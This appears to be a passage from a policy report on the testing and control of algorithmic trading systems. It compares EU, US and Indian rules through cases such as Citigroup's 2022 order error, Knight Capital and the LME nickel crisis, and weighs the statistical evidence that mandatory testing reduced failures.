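After the crash, the PRA ordered a skilled person review, in which an outside expert examines a firm at the firm's expense. The expert found that Citigroup had acted quickly to prevent a repeat, but that its testing of algorithms was inadequate because staff tested each system separately. Nobody had run a scenario through the whole chain of PTE, CitiSmart and XSOR, which an order passes through before it reaches an exchange.

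If a tester overrode a soft block in PTE, as a careless trader might, the test ended there. Nobody checked what CitiSmart would do with the order next. A bank can test every system this way, record a pass for each, and still not know whether one system will stop a mistake made in another.

An end-to-end test would have shown that London needed the New York limit, even without a realistic market. Suppose a tester had entered a $10 billion basket spread evenly over 349 companies. Each order would have been worth about $29 million, below PTE's $50 million soft block for single orders and far below its $2 billion hard block. Apart from possible warnings about daily volume, the only obstacle would have been the soft block on the whole basket. After one click, the tester would have seen $10 billion of orders arrive in CitiSmart.

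Typing errors are the best-known risk in order entry, and a tester could have tried an oversized order without foreseeing the circumstances of 2 May. The rarity of those circumstances is therefore less of an excuse than it seems, even though a tester could hardly have predicted a holiday, a failed price feed and a number in the wrong field on the same morning.

### The penalties

Of the three national regulators, only the PRA made a separate finding on testing. BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024), which concerns the bank's German subsidiary, cites the same two control failures that both British regulators found.

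| Regulator | Company | Fine | Main breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | Citigroup Global Markets Limited, London | £27,766,200 | Lack of skill and care; poor management and control; inadequate trading limits; failure to prevent erroneous orders |
| PRA | Citigroup Global Markets Limited, London | £33,880,000 | Lack of skill and care; ineffective risk management; poor organisation; inadequate trading limits; failure to prevent erroneous orders; failure to test and monitor systems fully |
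| BaFin | Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG, Frankfurt | €12,975,000 | Inadequate trading limits; failure to prevent erroneous orders |

The two British fines include a 30% discount for settling early. The FCA based its fine on the revenue, since May 2013, of the Delta One desks that used PTE. The New York desk got its limit on baskets that month, so in effect the FCA fined the bank for nine years without such a limit in London. The FCA had publicly called for better controls in its 2018 report on algorithmic trading, and it counted this against the bank.

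The German company had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to the London company, but BaFin held that the German company was still responsible for the design of its trading system. Under RTS 6, a firm is likewise responsible for software it buys from a supplier, and BaFin's decision confirms that a firm cannot pass on this responsibility even to its own parent group. The decision is a useful precedent for groups like those in Ireland, where local companies relied on controls designed elsewhere.

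Nasdaq's exchanges imposed smaller fines on the German company: 6 million kronor (about $552,000) in Stockholm and, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*, €350,000 in Helsinki. At the exchange rates that Banking Dive used, the three regulators' fines came to about $92 million, nearly twice what the bank lost on the trades. The pay committee of the German company's supervisory board considered the incident's effect on bonuses in 2024, according to Citigroup Global Markets Europe's annual report, *Lagebericht und Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2024*. The incident also led the EU to begin a review of pre-trade controls in January 2024.

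### Slow repairs, or faults that the process tolerated?

On a generous reading, the self-assessment worked but the repairs came too late. The bank admitted weaknesses on every point, made a plan and reported on its progress. The PRA accepted that, by the end of May 2022, Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the problems raised by its auditors and compliance staff, and the bank planned to fix the rest by the end of 2025. A large bank has many old systems and cannot replace them all in a year.

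The missing controls were not hard to install. Within four days of the crash, the bank had cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price threshold to 5%. By 13 May, 11 days after the crash, it had also added the limit on baskets and extended the daily-volume limit to CitiSmart orders. It had not made these changes in the 13 months it spent on its programme between the self-assessment and the crash.

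The regulators did not publish the 59 actions, so it is not known whether the basket limit was among them. If it was, the bank knew about the most dangerous gap on the desk and put less urgent work ahead of fixing it. If it was not, the self-assessment missed that gap while finding weaknesses elsewhere. Either possibility casts doubt on the idea that the self-assessment worked and only the repairs were slow.

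It seems more likely that the bank overlooked the gap. In 2022 an outside reviewer found that the inventory of mandatory controls omitted PTE's checks on daily volume and price, and listed one of XSOR's thresholds incorrectly. Staff working from this inventory would have had trouble noticing a control that was missing altogether. And because the bank had not ranked its weaknesses by past incidents and near misses, as the PRA had asked, it had no systematic way to prioritise order-entry mistakes.

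The checks on the repairs had a similar weakness. During the period, an external consultant and the internal auditors both confirmed that the bank had removed or reduced particular problems. They were checking whether the bank had completed the repairs on its list, and such a check is unlikely to reveal a fault that was never listed.

The PRA could have asked for the bank's inventory of risk controls and compared the New York and London desks. With a complete inventory, that comparison would have revealed the missing limit at once, but Citigroup's inventory was incomplete.

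## How did the United States and India do it differently, and with what result?

Citigroup's London company broke rules that required it to test its trading systems. A broker in New York would instead have faced a rule about limits on orders, because US law sets no detailed requirements for testing a trading algorithm before use. India goes further than the EU by requiring an exchange to approve an algorithm before it trades.

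### Limits and a chief executive's signature

The SEC adopted its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. According to *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (SEC, 2010), the rule covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a trading venue that is not a registered exchange. A broker that gives clients this access must apply risk controls to their orders as well as its own.

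The rule requires two kinds of automatic financial control. The first blocks orders that appear to be errors because their price or size is unreasonable or they look like duplicates. The second blocks orders that would take a client, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold. Suppose a broker allows a client $50 million of exposure, and the client holds $30 million of shares and has unfilled orders for another $15 million. The broker's system must refuse a new $10 million order, even if its price and size are normal.

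Brokers must also keep a written description of their controls and review the controls at least once a year. The chief executive then certifies that the controls comply and that the review took place, according to the SEC's guide to the rule. On its page about the Market Access Rule, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises brokers under SEC oversight, describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for this certification.

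Those tests check the limits, not the algorithms. The rule has no equivalent of the EU's simulation, conformance and stress tests, and requires only that controls be "reasonably designed". After Knight Capital's failure in 2012, the SEC had to decide for the first time, in an enforcement case, what that phrase meant for software.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs the episode in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

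The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders that morning. To let its clients take part, Knight had written new code for SMARS, the router that split parent orders into child orders. It was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The programmers reused Power Peg's activation flag, a yes-or-no setting. A "yes" would send an order to the exchange's new programme if the server had the new code, but would start Power Peg if the server still had the old code.

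Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code sequence and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if activated.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

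Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the recipients did not usually read them.

After the market opened, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and started Power Peg, which made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 per customer order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but this information did not reach SMARS.

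Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers as well.

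When Knight finally stopped the orders, it owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in 74 others. In 37 of the companies, the price had moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

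The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, about 2.6% of what the failure had cost the firm, and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

### Would a test of the new code have caught it?

The new code would almost certainly have passed a test, because it worked and the fault was on a server that did not have it. A simulation would have shown the router filling orders correctly, and a conformance test would have shown it sending valid messages.

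Suppose Knight had tested the installation by sending a dummy order with the flag set to "yes" through some of its live servers before the market opened. Testing one server at random would have given it a one-in-eight chance of finding the fault, and testing four would have given it a one-in-two chance. Only a test of all eight would have been sure to find it. The EU's requirement to test in a separate environment would not have helped here, because a separate environment does not show what is on the live machines.

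The SEC named three cheaper measures that could have worked. A second technician could have checked the installation. Knight could have connected the 97 e-mails to its monitoring. A written rule could have made staff retest Power Peg in 2005, which could have revealed that the counter no longer worked. The third is the closest to the EU's duty to retest after a substantial update, but a programmer probably wouldn't have considered a change to a function nobody had used for two years substantial. Citigroup's technicians made a similar misjudgement in 2021, when they switched off router checks they thought were redundant.

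Knight's gradual installation also did not serve as a pilot, because the exchange's programme began only on 1 August and the new code could not receive real orders of the new type before then. The kind of pilot RTS 6 requires would have capped the value of the first live orders. Knight lost about 7% of the combined value of its unwanted positions, so if a hard limit had kept those positions to $10 million, the same fault would have cost roughly $700,000.

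The yearly review was little help. In 2011, Knight's compliance department listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the later reviews required them to evaluate controls or only to note that they existed. The written description of the controls at first left out a major trading group, and Knight was still adding important systems to it when the chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012.

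Because of a drafting error, that certificate confirmed only that Knight had "processes" for complying. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements beneath it. All of them believed the firm complied, so a correctly worded certificate would also have been wrong.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery test, one desk kept using the test data when trading resumed on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

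The SEC treated Knight's lack of procedures for installing code as a breach of the Market Access Rule, although the rule mainly covers orders and limits. In effect, the SEC told brokers only after Knight's failure that "reasonably designed" controls include controls on software changes.

### Limits that were too high

In two later cases, limits were in place but failed. In June 2015 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay $7 million over an incident on 20 August 2013. According to the SEC, a configuration error turned provisional options orders into live ones priced at $1, and the firm sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour. Employees lifted automatic blocks that had begun to reject the orders. A test of the new configuration would have had a good chance of exposing the fault, because it affected orders in many options and gave them all the same implausible price.

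Merrill Lynch's case, which the SEC settled for $12.5 million in September 2016, had more to do with thresholds. The SEC found that the firm's controls had failed to prevent at least 15 disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, in which prices jumped or collapsed and then recovered. For one company, whose trading volume was usually about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days of normal trading. The FCA criticized the same kind of limit in London in 2018.

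Any inventory of Merrill's controls would have listed that limit, and a chief executive could have certified in good faith that the firm had one. To find the weakness, somebody had to compare the limit with each stock's normal trading volume.

FINRA still finds this problem. In its January 2025 oversight report, it criticised brokers that could not show why their limits were reasonable, and others that relied on suppliers' controls without understanding how they worked. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025) again includes market access among its market-integrity topics.

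### What US rules ask about the software itself

In March 2015 FINRA issued its *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices* for brokers that trade by algorithm. It drew on investigations that found some firms lacked proper procedures for creating, changing and testing algorithms. Its suggestions closely resemble RTS 6 and include tests by people who did not write the code, a separate development environment, small pilots, records of test results, and a way to switch off an algorithm quickly.

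FINRA stated that firms must have suitable procedures for testing their algorithms, but it offered the specific practices as things to "consider". It also warned that adopting them would not necessarily satisfy a firm's legal obligations. A careful broker could use the list much as a European one uses RTS 6, but a broker could also ignore most of it until something went wrong.

In 2016 the SEC approved a FINRA rule that requires the people who design, develop or significantly modify a broker's trading algorithms to register with FINRA. The EU's RTS 6 does not require individual developers to register, although it requires firms to employ enough competent staff.

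Regulation SCI, which the SEC adopted in November 2014, has more demanding technical requirements but applies mainly to exchanges and large alternative trading systems. The SEC's 2013 proposal, *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity*, set out the main duties. Exchanges must ensure that their systems have enough capacity, resilience and security and work as intended, and must require selected members to join scheduled tests of the exchanges' backup arrangements. SMARS was a broker's router, so the regulation would not have covered it. The SEC proposed extending Regulation SCI to the largest brokers in 2023 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

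### The testing rule that the CFTC dropped

Futures come under the CFTC, which came closest to a US version of the European testing rules. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), known as Regulation AT, would have required firms to:

- develop and test code in an environment isolated from live trading
- test all code and every change to it, both internally and on each exchange where the algorithm would trade
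- run algorithms regularly against historical data
- carry out regular stress tests under a variety of market conditions
- keep a record of who changed the code, when and why

The second duty went further than RTS 6, which requires new tests only after a substantial change. The CFTC wrote that such procedures might make events like the Knight failure less likely. It left the details of the tests to firms because it expected specific requirements to become obsolete.

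Most of the industry groups that commented on an earlier consultation supported testing but opposed standard procedures. The Futures Industry Association and the exchange operator CME said that a "major" change was hard to define objectively. KCG, the company Knight became after a merger, warned that an overly burdensome testing process could discourage improvements. It recommended installing software in phases and checking whether each change had succeeded. Another commenter warned that broad testing duties could lead firms to define "change" narrowly.

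The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, a public-interest group, argued that testing could reduce disruption more than any other proposed safeguard.

The fiercest argument was about other parts of the proposal. Regulation AT would have forced some trading firms to register with the CFTC even if they held no client money, and it would have let the agency demand their source code without a subpoena. The CFTC received 100 comment letters over three rounds and softened the proposal in 2016, but voted three to two in June 2020 to withdraw it.

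The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) gives three main reasons for withdrawing the proposed rule. The majority rejected the registration requirement and access to source code without a subpoena, and it no longer wanted to prescribe types of risk control. Heath Tarbert, the chairman, argued that the rule would have kept firms to a list of controls drawn up in 2015 while markets and computers kept changing. He also thought exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did. Commissioner Brian Quintenz added that exchanges and firms already had strong reasons to prevent failures.

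None of this is an argument against testing software before use. The majority could reasonably have counted the testing duties among the "detailed, prescriptive requirements" it did not want, but the 2015 text had set no scenarios or pass marks, and the CFTC had believed that most firms already followed similar practices. The CFTC seems to have dropped the testing duties mainly because they were in the same package as the source-code rule. Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who voted against withdrawal, said that dislike of a few provisions was no reason to discard the rest.

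The replacement, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), requires exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, to apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and to promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. An exchange can decide whether to require its members to test their systems.

Behnam asked whether this was more than "creating a box to check", since the CFTC believed that exchanges already addressed most or all of the risks. Better Markets, a campaign group, called the principles too imprecise to enforce. The CFTC replied that it had enforced broad principles before, including in a 2019 case against a clearing house, a company that guarantees trades between other firms.

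Both sides could cite an episode in the Eurodollar futures market, where the volume of data from activity reportedly rose tenfold in September and October 2019. The exchange responded without a new rule, raising its penalties for excessive messages and cutting off repeat offenders. But Behnam thought compulsory message limits could have prevented the episode.

### India: an exchange must say yes

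The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, issued guidelines in March 2012 that require brokers to get an exchange's permission for algorithmic trading. The guidelines also require automatic checks on price, quantity and order value. SEBI later required audits of brokers' algorithmic systems every six months. In 2018 it told exchanges to provide a simulated market for testing and to give each approved algorithm a unique identifier.

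If Heron, the invented share-selling program, traded in Mumbai, its broker would have to submit the algorithm to the exchange and wait for approval, because the bank's own sign-off would not be enough. The exchange could then trace each of Heron's orders to the approved program through its identifier. European supervisors can ask a firm for comparable records, but an Indian exchange has the information before the first trade.

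For years this system mainly served professional traders, while growing numbers of private investors ran programs through their brokers' software connections. On 4 February 2025, a SEBI circular on safer retail participation in algorithmic trading brought these programs into the approval system. Brokers are responsible for the algorithms they offer, algorithm suppliers must register with the exchanges, and an exchange must approve each algorithm. Programs may connect only from fixed internet addresses that the broker has recorded. SEBI postponed the start more than once, then set 1 April 2026 as the date the framework would apply to all brokers.

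The circular distinguishes "white box" algorithms, whose logic users can see and reproduce, from "black box" ones, whose logic they cannot. A supplier of black-box algorithms must register as a research analyst and keep a research report on each one. If the logic changes, the supplier must register the algorithm again. This trigger is clearer than the EU's "material change", but it depends on the supplier to disclose the change and barely addresses machine-learning models whose behaviour shifts through retraining while their code stays the same.

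In India, investors who write their own trading programs need to register them only if the programs send more than ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges. A program that sent nine orders a second throughout the trading day of six and a quarter hours would place 202,500 orders without needing individual approval. The threshold is based on speed, but a slow program with very large orders can also move the price of a thinly traded share.

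### Jane Street

SEBI's best-known case against an algorithmic trading firm concerns deliberate trading, not a software malfunction. In an interim order on 3 July 2025, SEBI accused Jane Street, a US firm that trades with its own money, of manipulating Indian share indices. It barred the firm from the market and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees (about $567 million) in alleged unlawful gains.

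According to SEBI's order, on the morning of 17 January 2024 Jane Street bought about 43.7 billion rupees' worth of shares and futures linked to an index of Indian banks. The purchases supported the index. At the same time, the firm built a much larger position in options that would gain if the index fell. It then sold the shares and futures, and the index declined. SEBI calculated that Jane Street lost 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made 7.3 billion on the options.

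Jane Street denies manipulation. It told its staff that SEBI's accusations were "extremely inflammatory" and that the trades were ordinary index arbitrage, in which a firm buys the index in the market where it is cheap, for instance through options, and sells the equivalent where it is expensive, for instance in shares. The dispute is therefore more about the purpose of the trades and their effect on prices than about whether they took place.

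Jane Street deposited the money in July 2025, and SEBI lifted the trading ban. In September the firm appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents the firm needed for its defence. SEBI's July order was interim, so its findings were provisional, and the appeal did not decide whether the firm had manipulated the market.

### What each design could have caught

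The table applies the three designs to these cases. The assessments are inferences from the published facts, and the last row assumes for the sake of argument that SEBI is right.

| Case | Exchange approves the algorithm first (India) | Firm tests and signs off (EU and UK) | Automatic limits without detailed tests (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Unlikely, because the new code worked | Only with a check of every live server, or a retest in 2005 | Yes, with a working block on duplicates or on total exposure |
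| Goldman Sachs, 2013 | Possibly, if the exchange tested the same configuration | Probably, with a test of the new configuration | Yes, if staff had left the blocks in place |
| Merrill Lynch, 2012–14 | Possibly, if the exchange compared limits with normal volumes | Yes, with a test order too large for the share | Only with lower limits |
| Jane Street, 2023–25 (alleged) | Unlikely | Unlikely | No, if each order was within its limits |

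Prior approval has a clear advantage over the other two designs in that somebody outside the firm can refuse. That outsider also sees many firms' algorithms and may recognise a mistake that a single firm would miss. But an exchange approves the version the broker submits. Knight would have submitted the new code, and the exchange would have had no reason to suspect that one server still had the old code. An exchange also earns money from trading, which gives it some reason to approve quickly.

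A limit can stop a failure whose cause nobody predicted. A cap on total exposure would have stopped Knight's orders whether they came from old code, a bad price feed or a typing error. This is the strongest argument for the American approach, and the Citigroup case supports it. But how well a limit works depends on where it is set, and US law, like EU law, leaves that choice to the firm.

Sending a deliberately oversized order shows at once whether a limit is low enough, so a rule that requires limits but includes little about testing them omits a simple way to find the fault in Merrill's controls. The EU's written rules require both limits and tests, the most complete design of the three, but they rely on firms to choose tests that are hard enough.

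None of the three designs does much to stop a trader who intends to distort the market, because every order can be valid and every program can work as its owner wants. Supervisors have to find such conduct by examining the trading itself. SEBI's inquiry into Jane Street followed press reports in April 2024 about a New York lawsuit in which the firm had accused a rival of stealing a valuable strategy for trading Indian options.

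## Did mandatory testing reduce failures?

The public knows what went wrong at Knight, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup because regulators punished them and published the reasons. Nobody publishes the faults that testing catches before launch. Suppose testers run Heron, the invented share-selling program, through a simulated crash, see it sell twice as many shares as it should, and send it back to the programmers. Heron goes live two months later without the fault. The public record would look the same if Heron had never had a fault, or if the bank had skipped the test and been lucky.

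Supervisors have published no count of the faults caught by mandatory testing, and no exchange or trade association in the EU, the UK or the US appears to have published one either. The chapters on testing and self-assessment in ESMA's 2021 review give firms' opinions of the tests but no figures for the faults the tests found. Firms must record every material change to an algorithm, so their files probably contain many of the figures, but no rule requires firms to total them.

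That leaves indirect evidence: the views of people who work with the rules, studies of prices, incident reports and the failures that became public.

### ESMA's verdict in 2021

ESMA itself gave the most favourable judgement. The Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021) summarised ESMA's view that "no fundamental issues have emerged" with the rules on algorithmic trading, that they had on the whole achieved their objectives, and that they did not need substantial revision.

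The vast majority of respondents to ESMA's consultation also rated the rules positively. Many said that algorithmic trading firms caused no major problems during the weeks of extreme market volatility that followed the COVID-19 outbreak in early 2020, and they took this as a sign that the rules were adequate.

This argument has some force, because the pandemic hit every firm at once and no firm could choose an easy scenario, as it can in its own simulations. But it needs a comparison with brokers in the United States, who traded through the same weeks without any rule that prescribed tests for their algorithms. If their programs also held up, Europe's results can't be credited to its testing rules. ESMA's summary of the replies mentions no such comparison. Firms also have their own reasons to test, since a runaway program can ruin them, as happened to Knight in 2012.

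Some respondents cited the same weeks when criticising the six-month window of the yearly stress test. A firm that ran the test in January 2020 would have based it on peak traffic from the second half of 2019, before the pandemic. If traffic in March exceeded double that peak, the firm's systems coped because it had built more capacity than the rule required.

ESMA was more guarded about testing than about the regime as a whole. It wrote that the testing rules "are perceived to have delivered on their objectives", which describes what respondents thought. Its trading figures covered only 2018 and 2019, when the rules already applied, so they could not show a change from before the rules. It also acknowledged that Brexit and the pandemic made the rules' impact harder to analyse.

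In the same month, September 2021, Citigroup's internal auditors found that the bank's testing teams could not demonstrate adequate tests of its trading controls. ESMA no longer had a role in supervising London and could not have known this. Still, a bank with weak tests can operate for years without incident under rules that are widely described as working. Citigroup's basket order came only seven months after the audit finding.

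### What studies of Germany's law measured

Germany's testing duties took effect on 14 November 2013, more than four years before the EU's. In the interim, firms elsewhere in the EU had only ESMA's guidelines, which created something close to an experiment. A researcher can compare German shares with, for example, French ones before and after the change. If both moved alike until the German law took effect and then diverged, the law is a plausible cause.

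Martin Haferkorn of Goethe University Frankfurt had the data for such a comparison in *High-Frequency Trading and Its Role in Fragmented Markets*, which covered shares of the largest companies on Deutsche Börse, Euronext Paris and BATS Chi-X, a rival venue that trades the same shares. Haferkorn concluded that high-frequency trading made markets more efficient, and that the German Act widened the gaps between prices on Deutsche Börse and BATS Chi-X. This is probably because fast traders normally close these gaps by buying a share where its price is lower and selling it where its price is higher, and the Act raised the cost of doing so.

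*The German high-frequency trading act* (Haferkorn and Zimmermann, 2017) examines the law's implications for market quality, meaning how cheaply and smoothly people can trade. Market quality is different from how often algorithms malfunction. Prices can become slightly less aligned while fewer programs run out of control.

The Act also changed too many things at once for anyone to isolate the effect of the tests. According to Deutsche Börse's *Balancing regulatory requirements*, high-frequency traders needed a licence from November 2013 or February 2014. In December 2013 the exchange introduced order-to-trade ratios, which limit how many orders a member may send for each trade it makes, and fees for excessive use of its systems. BaFin (2014) also lists a minimum tick size, the smallest step by which a price can move. Any of these could have changed trading that winter. The fees and ratios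 directly affect traders who send large numbers of orders, so they are more likely causes of the wider price gaps than the testing duties.

Other parts of the Act may have changed nothing. It required exchanges to interrupt trading when prices swing too far, but Deutsche Börse had long done so, as E-Finance Lab (2013), a Frankfurt research group, pointed out. A study that found no effect from this provision would show only that the exchange already complied.

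More than three years after the Act took effect, Germany's central bank still complained of a shortage of data, which it gave as the main reason so little was known about the extent and impact of high-frequency trading (Bundesbank, 2016).

### Counting flash crashes and trading halts

Another approach is to count mini flash crashes, in which the price of one share moves sharply up or down within a second or two. If faulty algorithms cause these crashes, better testing should make them rarer.

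Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, examined every mini flash crash in US shares during the four most volatile months of 2006 to 2011. They found that the crashes damaged liquidity, but traced them to the rules that connect US exchanges. A trader who wants to buy at a worse price on one exchange must first take the best offer on each of the others, but can ignore the offers behind it.

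Suppose exchange A offers 100 shares at $10.00 and its next shares at $10.50, while exchange B offers 100 shares at $10.01 and another 5,000 at $10.02. A trader who wants to buy quickly sends a pair of orders, 1,000 shares to A and 100 to B, marked as intermarket sweep orders. The order at B takes the 100 shares at $10.01. The order at A takes the first 100 shares and then jumps to $10.50, although B still has 5,000 shares on offer at $10.02. The trade data now contain a 5% price spike, even though the trader's program and the exchanges' systems all worked correctly.

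If this explanation is right, even perfect testing might not reduce the number of mini flash crashes, though a change in exchange rules could reduce it sharply. European markets have different rules, so a count of American crashes would also be weak evidence of RTS 6's effect.

Price records also do not show who or what was trading. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) describes a measure of algorithmic trading at Germany's Xetra exchange that had no equivalent in the United States, so the study tests how often a single trade dominates a crash. If single trades usually do, most crashes happen without the dangerous reactions between programs that RTS 6 simulations are supposed to reveal. More recent research, including several papers cited in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), examines how traders behave during these events and how splitting trading among many exchanges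 contributes to them, but not whether a testing law made crashes rarer.

Trading halts seem easier to count because an exchange knows when it has stopped a market, but the count also depends on the thresholds the exchange chooses. If it starts halting a share after a 5% move instead of a 10% move, halts will rise even if the algorithms are no worse. No public series of halts or exchange outages appears to separate out those caused by a member's faulty program. The London Metal Exchange (LME) is an example of how a simple count could be badly misleading.

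### Nickel in March 2022

In its other major case on market disorder since 2018, the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million on 19 March 2025 over its handling of the nickel market three years earlier. This was the FCA's first enforcement action against a UK exchange.

Like other venues that host algorithmic trading, the LME must have automatic controls on sharp price moves. It used price bands, which reject any order too far from the current price. On 7 March 2022, the nickel price rose by more than 65%, and one of these bands held back trading for the first time in any metal. A count of such interventions over the previous four years would have been zero.

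The next morning only junior staff in Hong Kong were on duty. Traders complained that the system was rejecting their orders, and at about 4:49 a.m. London time the staff switched the bands off. By 6:08, with the bands still off, the price had climbed from $60,000 to $101,365. The LME suspended nickel trading at 8:15 and cancelled that day's trades. Its senior managers had not known that the bands were off, and the exchange did not tell the FCA for more than two months, according to the FCA's final notice.

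The largest cause of the price rise was the interaction between the exchange and huge private contracts that the LME could not see, not a faulty algorithm. The FCA found that the exchange's failures had let the price rise much faster than it otherwise could have. The law firm Clifford Chance explains in *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025) that the FCA did not have to decide whether working price bands would have been enough. The LME stressed that the FCA had made no finding that the bands could have prevented the disorder. It later added a daily limit of 15% on price moves.

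The case is still relevant to testing because MiFID II requires exchanges to fully test whether their systems can keep trading orderly under severe stress. The software would have passed a test on its own, because the bands rejected high orders as intended. The weak point was the staff, who had been trained to look out for typing errors and rogue algorithms and otherwise to let genuine trades through. If the LME had run a drill in which nickel doubled in price overnight, the staff would probably have suspended the bands. The LME could have found this problem without a drill, because the team had described its habit of suspending the bands, and the risks of doing so, in an internal incident report in 2021.

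### Nine failures by cause

The table sorts the best-documented cases by their main cause. The judgements in the last column are inferences from the published facts, and they apply the EU and UK tests even to cases that happened elsewhere or before 2018.

| Case | Main cause | Could a required test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund's sell program, US, 2010 | Faulty logic: no limit on price or time | Possibly, in a simulated market that reacts; a replay would probably have missed it |
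| Michael Coscia, London, 2011 | Abusive conduct | No, because the program did what its owner wanted |
| Knight Capital, US, 2012 | Deployment error: old code on one server | Only with a check of every live server, or a retest after the change in 2005 |
| Merrill Lynch, US, 2012–14 | Badly set limits | Yes, with a test order far too large for the share |
| Goldman Sachs, US, 2013 | Deployment error: wrong configuration | Probably, with a test of the new configuration |
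| Citigroup's order router, London, 2021 | Deployment error: a control switched off by accident | Yes, with a retest after the change |
| Citigroup's basket order, London, 2022 | Input error, with no limit on the whole basket | Yes, with an oversized basket sent through every system |
| London Metal Exchange, 2022 | Missing limit: staff suspended the price bands | Not with a test of the software; possibly with a staff drill |
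| Jane Street, India, 2023–25 (alleged, and denied by the firm) | Abusive conduct | No |

Of the nine cases, only the 2010 sell program had trading logic that was dangerous in itself. Most of the others involved problems with limits, software changes or people. A fairly simple test had a good chance of exposing the fault in four of the nine, including both Citigroup cases. Those two happened after RTS 6 took effect. The bank was already required to test, but this did not ensure that it ran the useful tests.

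The single case of faulty logic among the public failures doesn't show whether simulations are worth the money. Simulation is good at finding bad logic, and faults that firms find before launch won't appear in a list of public failures. But the list would look much the same if faulty logic had always been rare and simulations caught almost nothing.

The list also depends on which cases regulators chose to investigate. The bank's botched closing-auction trade of 2018, slow basket of 2020 and router failure of 2021 became widely known when regulators described them in the penalty for the 2022 crash. Without the crash, the bank's record would probably have looked clean. According to ESMA's 2021 review, supervisors in 18 European countries had received 246 notices of algorithmic trading from local firms. How many of these firms have had similar incidents is unknown.

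### Why few incidents settle little

Even a complete list of serious failures would be short, and short lists are poor evidence. Suppose that before the rules Europe had one serious failure every three years. This rate is an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable European count for that period. RTS 6 has applied for almost nine years. If it changed nothing, those nine years would bring three serious failures on average, but the actual number would vary by chance. The usual formula for rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution, gives the probability of seeing none or only one:

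e⁻³ × (1 + 3) ≈ 0.20, or 20%

So even if the rules achieved nothing, there is a one-in-five chance that the record would look like a great success. If the rules instead halved the failure rate, nine years would bring 1.5 failures on average. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Serious failures in nine years | Chance if the rules changed nothing | Chance if the rules halved the rate |
|---|---|---|
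| None or one | 20% | 56% |
| Two | 22% | 25% |
| Three or more | 58% | 19% |

Even if the rules had halved the failure rate, there would be a 19% chance of three or more failures through bad luck, and critics would then wrongly call the rules useless.

The Citigroup crash clearly counts as a serious failure. If it is the only one, the record slightly favours the optimistic assumption, because a record this good is about 2.8 times as likely if the rules halved the failure rate as if they did nothing (56% against 20%). If the nickel crisis also counts, the total is two, which is almost equally likely under either assumption. The apparent success of the rules therefore depends on whether an analyst counts the nickel crisis, in which an exchange, not a trading firm, lost control and no algorithm malfunctioned.

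With the same assumed rate, it would take about 60 years of records to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a halving of the failure rate at the 5% significance level. Markets change greatly in far less time. In ESMA's data from 52 trading venues, bond trading was almost entirely non-algorithmic until mid-2019, but algorithms handled most of it in the third quarter of that year. More programs mean more chances to fail, so a constant number of failures could hide a real improvement.

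Small incidents are far more useful for this purpose, because there are so many more of them. The nearest thing to a usable count comes from the United States, where Regulation SCI makes exchanges and other central institutions report system problems to the SEC. In the SEC's *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024), staff estimated that each institution has five events a year that are more than trivial. With 48 institutions, that makes:

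5 × 48 = 240 events a year

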